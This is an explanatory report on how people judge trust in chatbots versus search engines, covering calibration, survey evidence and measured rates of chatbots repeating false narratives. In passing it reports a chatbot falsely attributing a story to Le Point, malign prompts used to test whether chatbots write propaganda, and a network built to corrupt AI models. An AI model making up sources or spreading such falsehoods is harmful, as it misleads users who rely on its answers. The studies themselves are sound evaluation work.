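# How people judge when to trust chatbots and search engines, and when everyday reliance on AI assistants becomes a safety concern

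## What does it mean to trust a chatbot or a search engine the right amount?

A search engine, such as Google or Bing, takes a few words and returns a ranked list of web pages. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, takes a question in ordinary language and writes a reply. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many lay users (people with no special expertise in the question or in AI) have started asking chatbots things they used to type into a search engine.

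Chatbots and search engines are both sometimes wrong, and a lay user often cannot tell from the answer alone. Researchers studied much the same problem for decades before chatbots existed, in pilots, ship crews and factory operators who worked alongside automatic controls. Their work led to the idea that the right amount of trust in a machine depends on how reliable it is. This idea covers both knowing how often a tool is right and knowing which of its answers are wrong, two abilities that are easy to confuse.

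### One question, two tools

Suppose someone wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Among the pages a search can turn up is the UK Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker*, where the advice is to eat the rice within 24 hours. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How long does rice last in the fridge?* passes on a figure of four to six days from the US Department of Health and Human Services, provided the fridge is cold enough and nobody left the rice out for more than two hours. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, gives three to four days. That is also the figure for leftovers in general in the Mayo Clinic's *How long can you safely keep leftovers in the refrigerator?*

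A searcher who sees these results side by side learns which reputable publishers disagree and that their numbers differ by a factor of up to six. The searcher may follow the British agency because they live in Britain, or open its page to see why it is so strict. The page explains that spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking and make the rice unsafe if it is left standing. Reading the sources takes time, and the searcher still has to choose which number to follow.

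A chatbot gives a single reply to the same question. In an invented example, it puts the limit at three to four days, advises cooling the rice quickly, and includes a link or two. The user can act on this within seconds, but won't learn from the reply that a national food agency advises throwing the rice away two or three days earlier.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, compare screenshots from May 2023 of two versions of Microsoft's Bing answering the same question about the cargo space of a 2020 Jeep Wrangler. Ordinary Bing returned advertisements, links to relevant pages and a highlighted snippet from one of them. The chat version returned a few sentences that a model had composed from web pages. The researchers argue that a results page gives people direct access to the sources, lets them see whether the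 sources agree, and shows publishers' names, which help them judge reliability. A composed answer has fewer of these clues. Links may be missing or appear as small footnotes, and the text does not always match the pages it cites. But the model reads and combines information that a searcher would otherwise have to gather page by page.

The two tools have since become harder to tell apart. Google now puts an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. By 2026 such answers appeared at the top of the results for most US queries, according to *Google Search*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for children. Google also offers AI Mode, which Common Sense Media (2026) describes as a chatbot-like interface inside the search engine, separate from Google's chatbot, Gemini. A user can ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue into a conversation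 in AI Mode. Google announced this feature in May 2026 in *A new era for AI Search*, where it said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and promised to keep the usual range of results.

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's documentation on how an AI Overview is produced. Google first runs an ordinary search and gives the model snippets from the ranked pages. The model may then run further searches on parts of the question. It writes an answer from what it has retrieved and links to pages that support the answer. Google chooses which of those links to display partly for variety and a clean layout, so the visible links may not be a full list of the model's sources. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies works in a broadly similar way.

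How easily users can get from an answer to its sources depends on design choices that change from month to month. In October 2026, Google announced more links inside its AI answers (Gangwar 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*), and a month later it began adding a block of article links below AI Mode's replies (Keverenge 2026, *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode*). But Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*, reported that the first link in an AI Overview was appearing later. It fell within the first third of the answer about 50% of the time by late November, down from more than 75% a few months earlier, so someone who reads only the opening lines is now less likely to see a source.

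Users can no longer tell from a product's name what kind of answer it gives. For judging trust, it matters more whether the user compares the sources or a model has already merged them. A model that draws on ten pages may give a better answer than a hurried person would find by opening one. But the user then has a single answer to accept or reject, while a results page offers several.

### Trust, reliance and verification

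In everyday speech, "trusting" a chatbot can mean thinking well of it, doing what it suggests, or not bothering to check. Researchers separate these meanings, mostly following *Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, engineers at the University of Iowa. The paper reviewed work on trust between people and on trust in machines. It defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an action, so a person can trust a machine without relying on it.

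Lee and See took the link between trust and reliance from psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but doesn't use it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Someone may also rely on a tool they have little trust in because they have no alternative. For questions and answers, it is enough to define trust slightly more narrowly, as a person's belief that a tool's answers are likely to be right. Reliance then means acting on an answer, whatever the person believes about the tool.

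Verification means checking an answer against another source before using it. A person who trusts a chatbot about the rice might still open the Food Standards Agency's page, because a mistake could seriously harm a frail guest. Another person might doubt the chatbot but eat the rice without checking.

People confuse believing an answer with relying on it when they describe their own habits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25. (A hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI model that is false or has no basis in its sources.) One participant reported trusting the information 100% when it was "ok to be wrong", and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. This is sensible as a description of reliance, because people should want more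 certainty before acting when an error would do more harm. It makes little sense as a description of belief, since an answer does not become less likely to be true when more depends on it. About 11% of the participants said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. Some may have meant that they check more when it matters, and some that they expect more errors on hard questions, but a survey that asks only about "trust" will not distinguish between the two.

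Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Both problems are older than chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Public worry about AI is mostly about overreliance, but underreliance also occurs with language models. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI helpers. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct help, and wrong help misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

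### Calibration and discrimination

In their 2004 review, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They draw calibrated trust as the diagonal on a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Overtrust, above the diagonal, leads people to use automation where they should not, and distrust, below it, leads them to neglect automation that would have helped. Lee and See credit the term "calibrated" to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994. Later researchers usually start from the 2004 review, and Ryser and colleagues built their study of ChatGPT users on it.

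A person's trust in a source's answers is calibrated when their confidence matches how often the answers are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If Ana, a user, is 90% sure of each answer, she is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell which 100 are wrong.

Ben uses the same chatbot and reads the same answers, but some strike him as shakier than others. He is 98% sure of 800 of them, and 784 of those are right. About the other 200 he is only 58% sure, and 116 of those are right. Ben is as well calibrated as Ana. But if each of them has time to check 200 answers, Ben can check his doubtful ones and will come across 84 of the 100 errors. Ana has to choose at random, and can expect to come across 20. (All these numbers are made up.)

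Unlike Ana, Ben has discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is how much more often a person accepts right answers than wrong ones. Lee and See described a related idea, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates more capable automation from less capable automation. They added specificity, which can be functional or temporal. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts some functions of a system more than others, for instance a chatbot's rewording of a letter more than its bus times. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's capability as conditions change. Resolution and specificity concern a system's capabilities, whereas discrimination concerns single answers, but all three imply that one overall level of trust is too coarse.

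Publishers' names on a search results page let people trust some results more than others, even when they know nothing about the subject. A chatbot's answer comes in one voice throughout, so a reader with a fair idea of how reliable the chatbot is in general may still have little basis for judging a particular sentence.

Ana's kind of knowledge still helps her decide which tool to use and whether a question is important enough to need a second source, but she can't use it to identify which answer to doubt.

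### What judgement adds to a tool's accuracy

Simple arithmetic connects these ideas to how often people end up with the right answer, which is what they ultimately care about. Let *p* be the share of the tool's answers that are right, *a* the chance that the user accepts a right answer, and *b* the chance that the user accepts a wrong one. Overreliance is *b*, underreliance is 1 − *a*, and discrimination is the gap *a* − *b*. A user who rejects an answer looks elsewhere and finds the right one there with probability *s*.

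The user can end up right in three ways: by accepting a right answer, by rejecting a right answer and then finding it again elsewhere, or by rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. Adding these up gives

final accuracy = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*s*

The values *p* = 0.90, *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.60 are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 questions, the tool answers 900 correctly. The user accepts 855 of those answers and rejects 45, then finds the right answer to 27 of the 45 questions by searching. Of the 100 wrong answers, the user accepts 80 and rejects 20, then finds the right answer to 12 of those 20 questions by searching. The user ends up with 855 + 27 + 12 = 894 right answers, a share of 0.894.

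Accepting every answer would have given 0.90. This user thinks about each answer, is more willing to accept right ones than wrong ones, looks elsewhere 65 times, and still ends up slightly worse off than someone who accepts everything. Right answers are so common that rejecting even 5% of them loses 18, while catching 20% of the errors recovers only 12.

Now let *b* fall to 0.40, so that the user rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers and finds the right answer to 36 of them. Final accuracy rises to 0.918. The break-even point lies at *b* = 0.70. In general, a user's judgement improves on the tool only when

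(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*s* > *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

The left side is the user's gain from catching errors, and the right side is the loss from false alarms. As *p* rises, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake, so users must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones to improve on a more accurate tool. The same calculation applies to professionals who review the work of AI systems.

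| How the user treats the answers | *a* | *b* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything and searches | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Accepts nine in ten at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.870 |
| Discriminates weakly | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Discriminates better | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.960 |

(*p* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.60 throughout.)

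Ana might try to act on her 90% confidence by accepting nine answers in ten at random. Because she isn't distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, *a* equals *b*, and the formula simplifies to *ap* + (1 − *a*)*s*, a weighted average of the tool's accuracy and her own. Each time she rejects an answer, her chance of being right falls from 90% to 60%. Her best policy is to accept every answer when *p* is larger than *s* and not to use the tool when *p* is smaller.

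The model treats every error as equally bad and checking as effortless. It also treats each answer as simply right or wrong, but for the rice question, 24 hours and four days may both be defensible for people who accept different levels of risk. The single value of *s* is probably the most doubtful simplification, because questions the tool gets wrong are likely to be harder than average, and so harder for the user too. If *s* were 0.30 on those questions and 0.60 on the rest, the better discriminator's 0.918 would drop to exactly 0.900, and being careful about which answers to trust would have gained nothing.

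### Why a trust rating cannot stand in for judgement

To estimate *a* and *b*, an experimenter has to know which answers were right and record what people did with each. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, people made their own decision before seeing an AI recommendation. For cases where the two differed, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they did not switch to. These shares correspond to *b* and 1 − *a*, but only for cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start.

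Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain the reason for that restriction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. If a person already has the right answer and the AI gives the same one, the final answer counts as a success even though the person never had to judge whether to rely on the AI. Asking for a first answer removes such coincidences, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so in at least some of their tests. However, this makes the tests less like ordinary life, where someone who asks a chatbot about rice usually has no first answer to switch from.

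Many studies also ask people to rate how much they trust the tool. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether people rely on the tool appropriately. A user may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

A trust rating has to be compared with *p*, the tool's accuracy. Trust of 90% is exactly right for a tool that is right 90% of the time, but much too high for one that is right 60% of the time. A score of six on a seven-point scale can't be compared with an accuracy at all. Even the right level of trust doesn't determine *a* and *b*, the shares of right and wrong answers that the user accepts. With the invented values used above, a user who accepts 90% of all answers at random ends up with an accuracy of 0.870. A user who accepts 96% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones could truthfully report the same 90% acceptance rate, but ends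 up with an accuracy of 0.924.

High trust may even go together with good judgement. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured how complacent people tended to be about automation. In the condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4% of its failures and the less complacent only 18.7%. Lee and See call this unexpected and suggest, as an idea still to be investigated, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. One condition of one laboratory study cannot establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that trusting people are gullible.

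High trust can also come from unnoticed errors. One participant surveyed by Ryser and colleagues put their trust in ChatGPT at "90-95%" because its answers were usually very good. This is a reasonable way to judge a tool, as long as the user finds out when it has been wrong. If a chatbot makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and a user only ever learns about 20 of them, the user will think it was right 98% of the time instead of 90%.

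## Why do many people find chatbots more useful than web search?

In August 2026, 77% of US adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), an article from the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may notice them more.

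Opinions of the summaries are lukewarm. According to the full article, reprinted by Inland News Today (2026), a quarter of people who have seen them find them extremely or very useful, 51% somewhat useful, and 24% not too useful or not at all useful. Of the same group, 58% have at least some trust in the information, up from 53% a year earlier, but only 7% trust it a lot.

Chatbot use has also grown quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 49% used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% used them every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, reported by 42% of all adults. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while only 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. By December, Park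 (2026) had reported in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that opinion had worsened further.

People still use web search more than chatbots for some purposes, including news. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true. Only 13% told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for news. The appeal of chatbots is easier to understand by looking at the particular kinds of work they save.

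### What a chatbot saves its user

A search engine works best with a few well-chosen words, so someone with a complicated question has to break it up first. Suppose a person cooked rice on Sunday, left it out for an hour, and wants to serve it on Wednesday to a grandmother who has been ill. They might look up how long rice keeps, then how long it can safely stand, then whether the advice changes for frail people, and fit the answers together. With a chatbot, they can describe the whole situation in one question. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025) compared Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot with ordinary Bing search. Two participants copied the entire task description into Copilot and started from there. Participants needed less planning with Copilot and found it helpful for getting started on an unfamiliar subject, where the right search words are hard to guess.

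A chatbot can give a detailed answer to a detailed question. But S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media at Penn State University, warned in a Penn State News *Q&A* that people who ask ChatGPT something specific tend to assume the response is specific too, when it is often generic.

The chatbot also combines the sources. One participant in the Copilot comparison complained that with ordinary Bing, "I need to open each link, select and synthesize useful points". This takes skill as well as time. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023) found that more educated people did better on search tasks with Google, but education made little difference with ChatGPT. If that holds for newer tools, people with less education benefit most from using a chatbot instead of a search engine.

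People can ask a chatbot follow-up questions without repeating the context. Someone who has asked about the rice can just add "what if it stood for three hours?" because the chatbot's software sends the model the earlier messages along with the new one. Sundar compares this to having a butler, who serves you better the more he knows about you.

But searching by chat can also be slow. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people chose a live event using filters, a chat, or both. Those who had only the chat took longer, were less satisfied with the search, and rated their chosen event significantly lower than people who used filters. They valued it at $24.97 on average, against $27.93 with filters and $30.44 with both tools. Some chat users seem to have spent a long time refining their requests. A filter for date or price shortens a list in one click and shows what is left, so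 a chatbot can save less time when people are picking from a catalogue. It probably helps more when they need an explanation or don't yet know what the options are.

Finally, chatbots can save people reading. Lieb (2025) found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that Google users who encountered an AI summary in March 2025 were less likely to click on a link than users who did not. This comparison can't show how much of the difference the summary caused, since Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a short answer can settle. But participants in the Copilot comparison also opened fewer documents with Copilot and spent a smaller share of their time on them. One recalled feeling tired after using Bing to research even a single aspect of a topic.

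*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that cites web pages, with ordinary Bing on three types of task. Bing Chat took less effort and gave users a better experience, and they found it no less credible. *From Search to Dialogue*, an experiment in which 120 people used both ChatGPT and Google for learning tasks, also found a better user experience and higher satisfaction with ChatGPT.

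People can be more satisfied with a chatbot than with web search without getting more accurate answers, as a study by Xu and colleagues shows. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers randomly assigned 95 people to use ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group spent less time on the tasks and rated the information more highly, but the two groups performed about equally well overall, and ChatGPT was weak on fact-checking. Users notice the saved effort immediately, even when they miss the errors. The chatbot in the study is long out of date, so we can infer little from it about how accurate people are with today's models.

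People also return to chatbots after good first experiences. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes an earlier study of people who had a chatbot and a search engine side by side. Many used the chatbot to avoid searching, and after seeing its strengths they were more inclined to use it for later tasks.

### Do chatbot users trust ChatGPT more than Google?

In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed Americans with experience of ChatGPT and Google about whether they found the tools useful and whether they believed the answers. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All 173 people in the final analysis used Google daily. Of these, 113 also used ChatGPT daily, and the other 60 used it weekly or monthly. Everyone rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

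| Statement | Daily users of both (mean) | Daily users of Google only (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite errors | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite errors | 3.52 | 2.72 |
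| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite errors | 3.48 | 2.68 |

Daily users of both ChatGPT and Google trusted Google about as much as the other participants did, but the two groups differed significantly on everything else. When they had to name the tool they trusted more, 58% of the daily users chose ChatGPT, while 83% of the others chose Google.

Yazan and colleagues read the last three rows as a willingness to trade accuracy for ease or human-likeness. Daily users of both leaned towards the trade, though only about halfway from neutral to "somewhat agree", and the other group leaned against it. The ratings show that many users put up with some errors, but not how much accuracy they would give up. Respondents were told that ChatGPT "sometimes provides incorrect or misleading information", but not how often, and a person who thinks Google is just as likely to mislead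 could agree without accepting any loss of accuracy. The researchers add that people who also use Google every day may tolerate errors in a chatbot because they can check its answers elsewhere.

Human-likeness was also only part of ChatGPT's appeal. Both groups' most common reason for preferring it was its personalised responses. People who used both tools daily ranked clearer answers second, while the Google group put more weight on speed for certain kinds of query. The Google group's favourite feature of ChatGPT's design was the absence of advertisements.

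The survey can't show whether people use ChatGPT daily because they trust it or have come to trust it by using it, and Yazan and colleagues leave this open. They also excluded nine people who used ChatGPT every day but not Google, because there were too few to analyse, so the survey provides almost no evidence about people who have given up web search. Their claim that middle-aged adults trust ChatGPT more despite using it less is weakly supported. It fits participants in their thirties, whose average trust was 4.26, but those aged 40 to 55 had the lowest average of any age group, 3.79, and the over-55s averaged 4.15.

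Two studies from 2024 had already reached conflicting findings, and both are now mainly of historical interest. For *Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?*, Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024) spoke to 14 people in five focus groups and one interview, according to Elon University. Participants trusted Google for its variety of results and its labels on sponsored links, and Wikipedia because anyone can correct a mistake. They liked being able to talk to ChatGPT and used it to search, but doubted its results because it gave no references. Sundar, one of the researchers, told Penn State News that most participants worked or studied in higher education and had heard a great deal about the failings of AI, so they were not a representative sample. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which removes part of the reason for these doubts.

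Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*, found higher trust in ChatGPT than in Google. They recruited 21 people on a university campus, all but one of them under 35. Each person looked up three health questions with Google and three with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 without web access. On a five-point scale, average trust in the information was 4.05 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. Trust in the tools themselves was lower, at 3.58 for ChatGPT and 3.31 for Google. The differences between the tools were small but statistically significant. In interviews, ten participants gave too much commercial information as a reason for doubting Google.

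Participants trusted ChatGPT slightly more than Google, but they rated their intention to use each tool for health questions almost equally, at 3.52 for ChatGPT and 3.57 for Google. Sun and colleagues measured trust rather than accuracy, so their ratings can't show whether ChatGPT deserved the higher trust.

### Why people use a tool they say they distrust

Jeffrey Gottfried, who led Pew's February survey, said of its respondents, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). At least 20% of adults both use chatbots and think AI will make their personal information less secure, since 49% do the first and 71% the second. The 40% who expect AI to harm society might not include any chatbot users, because the two groups add up to less than 100% of adults. In the August figures on AI summaries, 41% of people who had seen them had little or no trust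 in the information and 76% found it at least somewhat useful, so at least 17% must have found it useful despite distrusting it.

Much of this distrust has nothing to do with whether answers are right. Park attributes the latest rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education to young adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that most Americans lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. About three in ten people named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, but about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Someone can object to data centres, distrust the companies and worry about dangerous robots, and still think a chatbot is probably right about leftover rice. This would help explain why adults under 30 use AI more than older people but are also more likely to expect it to harm society.

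Pew's surveys on health show a similar split. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults in June 2026 were uncomfortable with AI being part of healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Yet *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that nearly all the people who use chatbots for health information find it helpful. The 60% were thinking about what might happen to them as patients, while the chatbot users were judging text they had asked for and could ignore. The users had also chosen to ask a chatbot, and people who got nothing from it have probably stopped.

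People sometimes find a text less credible when it appears to come from a source they trust more. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2024), from Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes an experiment in which people found identical text less credible as a Wikipedia article than as simulated output from ChatGPT or the voice assistant Alexa. The same people rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy of the three sources overall. The researchers suggest that errors may be easier to spot on a static page. In a related result, Sun and colleagues found that people who trusted Google also tended to trust the health information they found with it (a correlation of 0.61), while the link for ChatGPT was weaker and not statistically significant (0.28). With 21 participants, the difference between the two correlations could be chance.

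Low stakes explain some chatbot use. One of Sun and colleagues' participants would ignore online advice to take a pill but follow advice to drink water and stay in bed. Similarly, one ChatGPT user in Ryser and colleagues' survey worried less when it was "ok to be wrong". But people also ask chatbots about important matters. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice, and Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) mentions questions about health and household budgets among regular uses. Politics seems to be an exception so far. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that only 8% of adults asked chatbots about the 2026 US elections, though some of the others may not have been looking for election information.

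Even on serious questions, convenience can outweigh people's doubts about chatbots, because searching takes time and can also go wrong. But Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University poll, that 51% of LLM users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers. People hardly have to choose whether to use AI summaries, since reading one takes less effort than scrolling past it.

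Finally, the size of the gap depends on who answers the survey and what it asks. Rainie and Anderson found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week. Three months earlier, only 49% told Pew that they used chatbots at all. Growth is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the polls probably reached different people or led them to count different things as use. Smaller studies vary even more. Jung and colleagues' sceptics came from universities where warnings about AI were common, while Yazan and colleagues recruited people online who had already used ChatGPT.

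Surveys of chatbot users also leave out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them. Among US adults who did not use chatbots in February 2026, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten of these non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year.

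## How often are chatbots and search results wrong, and why do wrong answers read like right ones?

Surveys measure how much people trust chatbots and search engines, but whether the tools deserve that trust depends on how often each one is wrong. Published failure rates for chatbots range from about 4% to 90%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

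### Chatbots and search engines on the same questions

The most direct comparison is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026. The American public radio network worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates how reliable news sources are. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why it had happened. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex).

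On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time. One narrative blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview replied that the premise was wrong. The chatbots failed less often than the ordinary links on the first page of search results. AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but they failed more often than both the chatbots and the links. Google's summaries did best, while Bing's usually failed to debunk the narratives. However, Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 answers.

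NPR scored each chatbot answer and AI summary on whether it opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a debunk, one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was muddled. Because a page of links reaches no conclusion, a search results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. To compare the tools, the researchers looked at cases where nothing challenged the falsehood.

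This is generous to both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results with eight propaganda sites and one fact-check at the bottom passes, although someone who opens only the top link will read the falsehood. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An answer like that is muddled rather than a complete failure. Both tools therefore got credit for correct information that a hurried user might never reach, so the comparison can't show which of them leaves people better informed.

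Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that queries like these are "rare". The links would help a reader who followed them, though people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on anything. The point about rarity is partly right. NewsGuard chose these narratives because someone was actively spreading them, so its results don't imply that a quarter of chatbot answers on everyday topics such as leftover rice are wrong. But people often use search engines to check whether a story is true, and someone who has just come across a rumour will ask this sort of question.

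Better sources probably don't explain the chatbots' lead, since their answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to such outlets. But the chatbots sometimes commented on where a claim came from. When the researchers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Someone using a search engine would have to work that out from the publishers' names.

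### How the questions and the scoring move the rate

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots gaining web search, which led them to answer from whatever they found online instead of refusing.

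Debunks also rose from 51% to 65% in the same figures, so the chatbots became more useful overall. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in a press release. But a refusal only means the user has to search again, while a false answer may leave them believing a rumour. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so each answer became somewhat less trustworthy.

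The wording of the questions matters even more. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from a malign user who wants to spread the claim, for instance as a news story. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) gives one French chatbot's results for each type of prompt. In English, Le Chat repeated the false claim in one of ten replies to neutral questions, six of ten to leading questions, and eight of ten to malign requests. Its failure rate is 50% across all prompts, 35% without the malign ones, and 10% for neutral questions alone.

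In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the malign prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to study them, but they are poor evidence of how far a lay user can trust the answers, because someone who asks for a fake news story and gets one has not been misled.

The rate also depends on the month's news. Talbot and Olson (2025) reported in *AI False Claims Monitor* that chatbots repeated false claims 28% of the time in June 2025, when war broke out between Israel and Iran and rumours spread faster than corrections. The rate fell to 20% in July, which NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) links to a quieter news month, and rose to 35% in August. Because the rate changes so much from month to month, a difference between one August and the next is weak evidence of a trend.

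By July 2026, NewsGuard had taken malign prompts out of its headline figure. Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English. This is close to the result from NPR, which used the same two kinds of question in the same month. Some or all of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from leaving out the malign prompts. In English, the chatbots repeated 33% of claims about Taiwan but only 15% of claims about the West, probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news and Chinese state media fill the gap.

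Propagandists try to create such conditions deliberately. Lawfare describes the Moscow-based Pravda network, which publishes tens of thousands of articles a week to dominate search engines and corrupt AI models. But false claims can also appear in well-known outlets. In June 2025, six of 11 chatbots told NewsGuard, falsely, that flight data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. Talbot and Olson note that *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the claim, so an ordinary search would have turned it up there too.

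*Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, describes more than 12,500 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in the months before May 2026. On US elections, 90% of the answers failed. An answer failed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean, or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed only for partisan lean or sourcing. In a 2025 study by European and other broadcasters, the German broadcaster DW also found significant issues in 53% of AI assistants' answers to its questions, but problems with accuracy in only 29%.

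Even 36% needs some interpretation, because one wrong detail is enough to count against a whole answer. If each answer makes 13 factual claims, and each claim independently has a 97% chance of being right, about a third of answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.97¹³, or about 33%). Some of the errors Forum AI found were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. How much such an error matters depends on whether the user needed that detail.

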